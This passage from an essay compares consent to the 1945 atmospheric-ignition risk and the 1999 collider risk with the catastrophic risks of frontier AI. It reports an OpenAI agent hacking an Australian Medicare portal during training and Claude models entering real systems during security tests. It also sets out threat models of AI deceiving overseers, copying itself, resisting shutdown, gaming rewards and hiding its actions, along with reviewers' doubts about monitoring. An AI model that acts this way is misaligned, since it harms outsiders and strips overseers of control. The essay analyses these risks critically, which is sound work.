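Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton wrote in his memoir that if an explosion might ignite the air or the oceans, "these bombs must never be made" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age*, 2017). Meanwhile Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could react. He said in a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found it "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

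Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and the two apparently wrote a report in 1943. Bethe thought Konopinski's calculations were much better than his own and said they had settled the matter before the Trinity test. But the detailed paper now cited, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test.

Retellings often get the order of the calculations, the test and the 1946 paper wrong. Jason Matheny, then director of the research centre CSET, wrote that physicists did the calculations only after the test. A passage quoted in the online discussion *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* dates the paper to six months before the test. Häggström writes that the test went ahead despite the doubts in the paper's last sentence, but that sentence was written a year after the test.

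The physicists had therefore done calculations before the first test, but the argument in the 1946 paper may be better than the one they had in July 1945. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to exaggerate the difference.

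### Why the air does not burn

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so two nitrogen nuclei fuse only if they collide extremely fast, which in a gas requires an extremely high temperature. When they fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release energy. The reaction spreads only if this energy heats the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse.

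But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes because the air is transparent to it. The air can keep burning only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these two rates at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they hit each other hard enough, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous plausible reaction.

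They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it fell below 1, the air could burn. On their assumptions, the factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose 160 units of energy for every 100 it gained. They found this disquieting, and the margin is not wide given that the world was at stake.

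But no bomb could have heated the air that much. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, some 100,000 times too low. A bomb would also have had to heat a lot of air at once, because the helium nuclei would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy. Even if no energy were wasted, heating a ball of air with that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, whereas about one kilogram fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

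Bethe also gave the public an argument that did not depend on the secret work. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water, yet their nuclear reactions take millions of years. The sun keeps burning only because its bulk traps its radiation, whereas a small volume of hot air or water cools almost at once. Bethe admitted that astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars came partly from theory, so he offered the argument only as supporting evidence.

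Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless could not exclude the possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread disastrous contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

In 1951, before the first large hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the ignition calculation, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air that was far more reactive than real air. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy, and called ignition "completely impossible".

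### Three in a million, ten per cent or zero

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances of vaporising the earth had been "more than approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chances were slightly lower. Horgan reverses the numbers to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

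Bethe rejected the number. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations.

There are other reasons to doubt her account. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. She also quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run the chance" of ending mankind, which sounds like a refusal to accept any risk. The 1946 paper gives a ratio of energies, not a probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could turn a safety factor of 1.6 into three chances in a million. In support of her account, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed the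 article, but this is weak evidence because people often leave newspaper articles uncorrected.

Bethe's certainty may also be slightly overstated. In a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played down the concerns that lingered in 1945. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of ignition. But he later told Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that before the first explosions nobody had shown by calculation that the chance was zero. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) quotes the later remark from Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*.

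Hawkins could have been right both times. A calculation can show that something is impossible if the theory is correct and nobody has forgotten anything, but it cannot show that both are true. In 1942 the same physicists thought an atomic bomb would easily ignite liquid deuterium, and they later found that it was very difficult. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made the opposite kind of mistake in 1954, when they underestimated its power. Any honest estimate of the probability of atmospheric ignition in 1945 would have consisted mostly of the chance of a mistake, which nobody knew how to measure.

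The story that Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent is much weaker. Ellsberg quotes, second-hand, a remark that ignition would be a miracle and that Fermi reckoned "the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent". Giving a miracle one chance in ten was probably a joke. Matheny repeats the figure without mentioning the miracle, so it reads like an estimate. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger and offered bets on it at Trinity to relieve the tension. Ellsberg says that Fermi disagreed with Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible, but a careful experimenter could disagree without thinking the chance was anywhere near 10 per cent.

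The physicists who had followed the calculations very likely expected the atmosphere not to ignite, but some other people were less sure. When the chemist James Conant watched the test, the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Setting a limit

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, AI Impacts calculates, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. The war in East Asia and the Pacific was killing roughly 13,000 people a day, so under the expected-benefit rule a bomb that ended it even one day sooner would have justified the risk. Most people in neutral countries would have borne the same risk of death and gained much less.

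The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. If ten trillion people could live in the future, the low end of the range AI Impacts cites, the expected loss rises to 30 million lives. Ending the war a day sooner would have saved far fewer.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to open a heavy-ion collider, and press reports suggested that it might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked a committee to investigate. The main worry was strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The committee, Busza and colleagues, thought theory alone ruled this out. They also used the moon's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster. Depending on the assumptions, the limit was between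 one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion. Dar and colleagues, whose report the European laboratory CERN published, used the frequency of exploding stars and got an upper limit of two in 100 million.

Dar and colleagues called their figure "a safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this bound allowed 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would let the collider run if its radiation was certain to kill 120 people. He used ordinary limits on radiation hazards to propose that the risk of extinction should not exceed one in a quadrillion (a one with fifteen zeros) per year. His limit was ten million times lower if future generations were counted.

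| Limit or bound | Risk of killing everyone | Expected deaths among people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's limit for the atomic bomb, according to Buck | 3 in 1 million | 7,000 |
| Dar and colleagues' bound for the collider, over ten years | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Kent's limit, ignoring future people | 1 in 1 quadrillion per year | 1 every 170,000 years |

The collider figures are upper bounds based on the available evidence, and the real risk may have been zero. Kent's complaint is still fair, because anyone who calls an upper bound safe is saying they would accept a risk that high. Busza and colleagues seem to have become uneasy about saying that. They called their bounds comfortable in the first version of their report, but in the final version they declined to say what risk was acceptable.

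Kent's limits are hard to apply, though, because no committee is so reliable that its reasoning goes wrong only once in a quadrillion times. A laboratory could meet his standard only by ignoring the chance that its experts had made a mistake. Limits this low also bring back the problem of paralysis. Häggström remarks that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He thinks that chance is greater than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Nobody knows whether it is also greater than Kent's stricter limit of one in 10<sup>22</sup>, but people would not stay at home because of that uncertainty.

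His proposals about procedure are more useful. He wanted experts to agree on a limit well before any risky experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. If Buck's account is right, Compton chose the limit himself, and the project then calculated a risk just below it. An outsider would have wanted to know whether Compton really set the limit before the project calculated the risk.

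### Risks that add up

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a much higher limit for AI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest chance of extinction they would accept in return for what advanced AI might bring, and said that his own "might be as high as" 2 per cent if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. With eight billion people alive, that is 160 million expected deaths. He argued in defence that many other things threaten human extinction and that AI might prevent some of them.

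This view makes sense when a person applies it to his own life. But in the legend, Faust staked only his own soul, whereas Aaronson could not accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for himself without also imposing it on a neighbour who would accept none.

Häggström's warning about repeated releases applies to any such limit. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3 per cent. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2 per cent would mean limiting the risk of each to about one in 1,700.

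Häggström's figure of more than 50 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that the risks of separate releases are independent. Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air depended on a fact of physics that was the same for every bomb of that kind, so once one had gone off harmlessly, exploding another added almost nothing to the risk. If the danger from AI similarly depended on a single fact about how all such models work, the total risk from 35 releases might be hardly more than 2 per cent. But companies keep making their models more capable, so surviving one release shows less about the next. Bethe likewise wrote that anyone planning to test an improved bomb would have to examine the danger afresh. Häggström's figure is therefore towards the high end, but a regulator would still be unwise to judge each release on its own.

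### The reactor in Chicago

The bomb project had risked other people's safety before Trinity. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno points out in *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First*, published by The Hastings Center, that nobody asked the people of Chicago for permission to run the reactor, or the world's population for permission to test the bomb.

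Moreno also claims that if the calculations for the reactor had been wrong, "a large part of Chicago would have ceased to exist". This is almost certainly an exaggeration. The reactor used natural uranium and slow neutrons, and a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would have fizzled. If Fermi's team had lost control, the pile could have overheated, caught fire and spread radioactive material through a crowded neighbourhood. That would not have destroyed the city, but it would have been serious enough to support Moreno's point about consent.

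Compton, who was in charge, recalled in his memoir that he did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, for permission. He thought Hutchins could not judge the danger independently and would have had to refuse to protect the university, which Compton believed would have been the wrong answer. Compton may have been right about the reactor, which worked safely. But someone who does not ask because he expects a refusal cannot claim that the other person would have consented.

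### Whether the physicists could decide for everyone

Since the atmosphere did not ignite, people can object only to having been exposed to the risk. Whether that objection is justified depends on what the physicists knew when they exploded the bomb on 16 July 1945, rather than in 1942, because Teller endangered nobody by raising the question then.

Smith measures a risk by how much would need special explanation if the harm came about. If the air had caught fire, it would have needed an extraordinary explanation, because physicists would have been badly wrong about both how nuclei fuse and how hot gas loses energy. So on his view the test probably infringed nobody's right against being burned up with the atmosphere, even if someone puts the chance at three in a million.

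If the physicists had had a bomb in 1942 and had exploded it before Bethe did his calculation, merely hoping that Teller was wrong, they would have gambled with everyone's life, even though the air would not have burned. They could not have defended themselves afterwards by pointing out that everyone was fine. The test in 1945 was different because by then they had good grounds for dismissing the danger.

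It is less clear that the scientists were entitled to decide that their grounds were good enough. Moreno recalls an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953, using the Chicago reactor as an example. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much certainty is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Bethe was better placed than almost anyone to judge whether nitrogen would burn, but he had no special authority to decide how sure he had to be before risking other people's lives.

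On the domination account, the main complaint is that everyone alive depended on a few people who checked their own work in secret and whom no one outside could stop. The physicists shared the danger, which gave them an excellent reason to be careful. But they had also spent years on the bomb and badly wanted it to work, and such a desire can distort a person's judgement even when their own life is at stake.

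AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the worry about igniting the atmosphere "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", so officials kept asking about it. But according to Future and Cosmos, there is no record that anyone told a US president. Hitler apparently did know of the danger, and was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer.

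Asking 2.3 billion people for consent would have been impossible in wartime, and it would have been strange to ask them to accept a risk that the physicists were nearly sure did not exist. But Oppenheimer could have given the calculation to physicists who had no part in designing the bomb and told them to look for mistakes. Someone could also have told the president how much doubt remained and let him decide whether it was small enough. Either step would have let someone other than the bomb's designers judge the risk, though neither would have given the project everyone's consent.

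Secrecy was the obvious obstacle, but it did not last long. By March 1946 Bethe was explaining the physics in a magazine that anyone could buy, in response to a public debate about whether bombs could ignite the air or the sea. The fear was therefore already well known thirteen years before Buck's article. That same month the physicist Percy Bridgman, who would win that year's Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the navy's plan to explode a bomb under water at Bikini. Bridgman said he was no expert in nuclear physics, but the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. Bethe's article was a good answer to Bridgman because readers with some training could check it themselves.

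Other scientists have been more open before taking a risk. In 1974 a committee of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they did, although they disagreed about the danger. The next year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules, with twelve journalists invited. People who search for extraterrestrial signals have gone further on paper. Their declaration of principles says that nobody should reply to a confirmed signal without the consent of a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations. In 2007 a committee drafted a similar rule for sending messages before any contact, but the field never adopted it.

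Bethe had stronger evidence of safety than a developer of frontier AI has, although the developer might claim to be in his position because it understands its own models best and has tested them. Häggström compares the 1946 paper with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and likewise called for more research. The wording is similar, but the 1946 paper had a stronger basis. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could make the worst assumptions that physics allowed and show that the air would still cool, so Bethe could at least show the public why it had not needed to worry. OpenAI had tests of what one model could do, but no theory from which to calculate how a more capable one would behave.

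## Frontier AI: who is exposed, to how much risk, and who gains

If officials had warned them, a family in St George, Utah, could have escaped the worst of the fallout from the Nevada tests by moving away. Moving would not protect anyone from an AI system able to kill or disempower everyone, which would threaten a herder in Mongolia who has never owned a computer as much as an engineer in San Francisco.

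A person who gives up chatbots avoids whatever harm they do to their users, but his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe hardly changes. Most people live in countries without a frontier developer. Their governments can regulate the AI products sold there, but they cannot order a company in California to stop training a model. Even the people who build the models cannot escape the risk by quitting. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic when he decided that the race was too dangerous, but leaving did not make him any safer.

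### How a catastrophe might happen

Researchers fear catastrophes that start with people misusing AI as well as ones that start with the AI itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives examples of both. AI could make it much easier for a terrorist to design a biological weapon. An AI system could also deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown.

An AI system might act in ways no company wants because developers do not write its goals into it line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour they like, and it may end up pursuing something slightly different, such as a high test score instead of software that works. This is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could be dangerous in a system that can run programs and spend money. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes, so the system might hide what it was doing.

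The danger would grow if AI systems took over improving AI and built their successors faster than people could check them. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die.

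Any of these steps might not happen. Developers may learn to train models reliably, or catch a dangerous one in time. The likelihood of the whole sequence depends on systems nobody has built yet.

### What the estimates measure

The estimates of the chance of doom that Axios collects from prominent people in AI are personal judgements. Axios says that inside an AI laboratory, "a 10 per cent chance of doom" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

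For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. In this Delphi study, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and could revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. Assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic.

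In this study, though, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths would be about one in every 8,000 people worldwide. A computer virus that caused more than $100 billion in losses without hurting anyone would also count.

The experts may also lean towards alarm. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They cite forecasting tournaments that produced far lower estimates, partly because the tournaments asked about far worse events.

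| Whose estimate | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | AI kills everyone within a decade | over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe | up to 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Delphi experts (2025), no new precautions | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe, as the study defines it, by 2030 | 21.5% |
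| Delphi experts (2025), cost-effective precautions | The same | 12% |
| Forecasting tournament (2023) | AI causes human extinction this century | about 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments | A catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

Hubinger's figure is about 30 to 1,000 times those in the last row. Some of that gap may reflect his longer period and how much AI has advanced since 2023. But much of it is disagreement, and nobody has a calculation like the physicists' to settle it. Even the low figures are not negligible. A 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and that chance is more than thirty times the limit that Compton supposedly set for the bomb.

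### Low for now

Anthropic's official assessments look much more reassuring, because they cover only models that the company has already built. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models in use in summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This finding need not contradict the 10 per cent forecast by Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, because his forecast is about the next decade. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low", though it said the evidence could still support "very low".

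METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought the August rating was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will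 rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. So someone who accepted the July 2026 models because of the low rating would not thereby have accepted later models.

The review was fairly light because the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

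METR had much more access for that work and for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the study's conclusions about risk, because it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since a faster race might endanger everyone, but the makers of the bomb also had respectable reasons for secrecy, and in both cases the people exposed have to trust a judgement they cannot check.

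### If the sceptics are right

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies avoid regulation by talking about vast future dangers so that present ones look small. Cigarette companies took a different approach in December 1953, when the heads of several American firms met to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and that none of the executives observed it.

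In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that the heads of several AI companies warned of existential risk in September 2026, just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

Executives' commercial motive to exaggerate risk is a good reason to distrust what they say about it, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Lennard sets aside the question of what the executives believe. Kayser-Bril goes further and says their claims owe more to films like *The Terminator* than to facts, but he does not answer the technical arguments. A commercial motive also doesn't explain the views of someone like Yampolskiy, who wants superintelligence banned permanently.

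If the sceptics are right that fears of an AI catastrophe are unfounded, frontier developers are not exposing people to a risk like the feared ignition of the atmosphere, but they may still be imposing other harms. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake did not consent to it, and neither did a family living next to a new data centre. Saeri and colleagues first planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

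People can also worry about both kinds of harm. When the Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 24 per cent the concentration of power, and 22 per cent disinformation.

### A developer who believes in the danger

Suppose a factory owner has a drum of waste that he thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being poisonous. Proper disposal is expensive, so he tips the waste into the town's reservoir. It turns out to be salt water and nobody is hurt, but the townspeople would still be justified in being furious, because he was willing to risk their lives to save money.

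The factory owner's responsibility depends partly on why he thought the drum might be dangerous. If it had a faded warning label, he imposed a risk on the town. A developer who has good evidence that AI might kill everyone likewise imposes a risk on other people, even if the AI later proves harmless. If the factory owner's only reason was a bad dream, it is harder to say that he endangered anyone, though the town should still keep him away from its reservoir.

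Developers who believe in the danger therefore cannot excuse themselves by citing sceptics. If Amodei thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly, he has to justify his work at that level of risk. He argues that Anthropic makes that outcome less likely. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. He listed costly steps Anthropic had taken, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons. This repeats the earlier argument about a less careful rival and is open to the same doubts.

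If Kayser-Bril is right to suspect that executives who talk about extinction don't believe in it, they are not knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, but they are dishonestly frightening people for profit.

### Who gains

Saeri and colleagues also asked who was most vulnerable to the 24 risks and who was responsible for dealing with them. On a five-point scale, users and the general public had a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The public's median responsibility rating was only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI had medians of 4 or 5 for responsibility but typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Economists call this kind of mismatch moral hazard, because people take less care when others suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

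Moral hazard describes an AI-assisted attack on a bank better than it describes extinction, which would kill the developers too. But people who face the same danger may have very unequal reasons to accept it. Axios reports that Anthropic could be valued at $2 trillion when it goes public. If AI goes well, the company's investors and many of its staff will be rich. A herder in Mongolia stands to gain less, but he would die along with them if AI killed everyone.

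Anthropic has promised some of its gains to others. Mowshowitz mentions a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion, it comes to $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person alive. If a life is valued at $10 million, $12.50 would compensate a person for a one-in-800,000 risk of death. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is at least 80,000 times as high.

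Users gain more directly. OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025) promised Australians faster scientific discovery, better health care and education, and higher productivity. According to an OpenAI report cited in The Medical Republic's *ChatGPT Health rolls out in Australia*, 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. Presumably some get useful advice they could not have got from a doctor that day, and others get bad advice. The largest gains would go to patients with diseases that AI might help to cure, which includes nearly everyone if Bostrom is right about ageing. A new antibiotic discovered by an AI model could also save villagers who had never heard of the company that made the model, if the drug were cheap enough.

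People whose work AI takes over may lose more than they gain. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11 per cent, even with cost-effective precautions. A translator might lose her livelihood to one model and later survive cancer because of another. She could well be better off overall, but she would not have consented to the exchange.

The downwinders got the fallout and no special benefit, so they could object that they bore far more than their share of the danger. If AI killed everyone, the danger would have been equal, but the herder could object that other people stood to gain much more from taking the risk. Frontier developers have a better answer for him than the Atomic Energy Commission had for Utah's sheep farmers, because AI might make his own life much longer and easier, though nobody has guaranteed him those benefits.

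### The Medicare breach

An AI model has already caused trouble for Australians, none of whom was using it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.

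An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models hacked an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia could not have prevented it by banning ChatGPT, because it happened during OpenAI's internal training.

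OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "unacceptable" and criticised the delay.

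For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. That excuses its silence, but it should have watched an agent that lacked the usual safeguards more closely. OpenAI knew for the next four weeks, while the hole in the portal stayed open to anyone else who found it.

OpenAI also said in the email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In its public apology on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said that the model had retrieved some. It may have learned more in between. In both accounts, it said it had found no sign that the model had accessed patients' records.

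The harm was tiny compared with what fallout did to the downwinders, and the redress came much faster. OpenAI offered money for cyber defences and on 6 October conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

The OpenAI case shows that a developer can take weeks to notice what its own agents have done to outsiders, though breaking into a website to finish a research task is far less serious than killing everyone. OpenAI is not the only developer with this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed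 one of the four, which took place in January 2026 and came to light only in August. The company has since notified everyone affected.

Australia's government is reviewing whether AI companies should have to report such incidents, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

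## Has the public agreed to the risks of frontier AI?

Unlike people living near the Trinity site, who had never heard of the atomic bomb, anyone who reads a newspaper can object to frontier AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). That same month, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

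The army could say that asking the ranchers would have revealed the secret. Frontier developers don't have that excuse, because the public already knows roughly what they are trying to build. Someone could therefore ask the public whether it accepts the risks. Some would say that the public has in effect already agreed, by using AI or by electing governments that let the work continue.

### What outsiders cannot see

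People debate the risks of frontier AI openly, but without access to much of the evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released. They told Mills that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that staff were debating whether to release future models at all. Mills does not name the sources, so outsiders cannot easily check their claims.

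Keeping the strongest models inside the companies might protect people from criminals who would misuse them, but the public would never see the systems that worry insiders most. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders could judge the model's ability only from what the company chose to show them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei counts Anthropic's August risk report among the company's efforts to inform the public, but the version he links to is redacted. The American government has been even less open. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Citizens may be unable to learn from either the company or the government what result would have stopped a model's release.

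Coxon says the public also hears a softened account of the danger. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he complains that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If they do this to keep people from objecting, it damages consent more than honest ignorance would. But executives don't always soften the danger in public. Amodei has said there is a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly.

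A company could still describe the danger, admit what it was withholding, explain why, and ask people for their consent. But those who said yes would mostly be agreeing to the models they knew about.

### Agreement by use

More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice. If conduct can express consent, many of them appear to have given it.

An act counts as tacit consent only if people understand what it means and can refuse by not doing it. Someone who types a question into a chatbot accepts that the answer may be wrong, and perhaps that the company will keep a record of it. She does not agree that the company may build a superintelligence, any more than a woman who buys a train ticket agrees to the railway's plan for a tunnel under her neighbour's house. Her fare may help pay for the tunnel and so give her a tiny share of the responsibility for it, but buying the ticket did not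 give the railway permission to build it.

A chatbot user cannot refuse the risks of frontier AI by giving up the chatbot, because she would be in as much danger as before. Some users also have little choice about using one, because their employers expect it.

People who use AI show that they find today's AI worth having, but they can still oppose what comes next, just as someone can drive to work every day and campaign for lower speed limits. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic when it went public are closer to having agreed to the risks, since they chose to back the project in the hope of profiting from it.

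The argument from use also leaves out the roughly seven billion people who are not users. Even if every user had knowingly agreed to the risk, they would be like passengers who tell Häggström's taxi driver to jump the drawbridge while seven times as many people stand underneath.

### What the polls can show

Pollsters have asked some of the people exposed to these risks what they think about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The poll asked Americans whether the pace of AI development was "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whether anyone should develop superhuman AI at all. In Britain, the polling company YouGov asked adults similar questions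 for ControlAI, another campaign group. The Pew Research Center has compared attitudes to AI across 25 countries.

| Poll | People asked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast: 64%; about right: 27%; too slow: 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until proven safe and controllable: 64%; support for fast, unregulated development: 5% |
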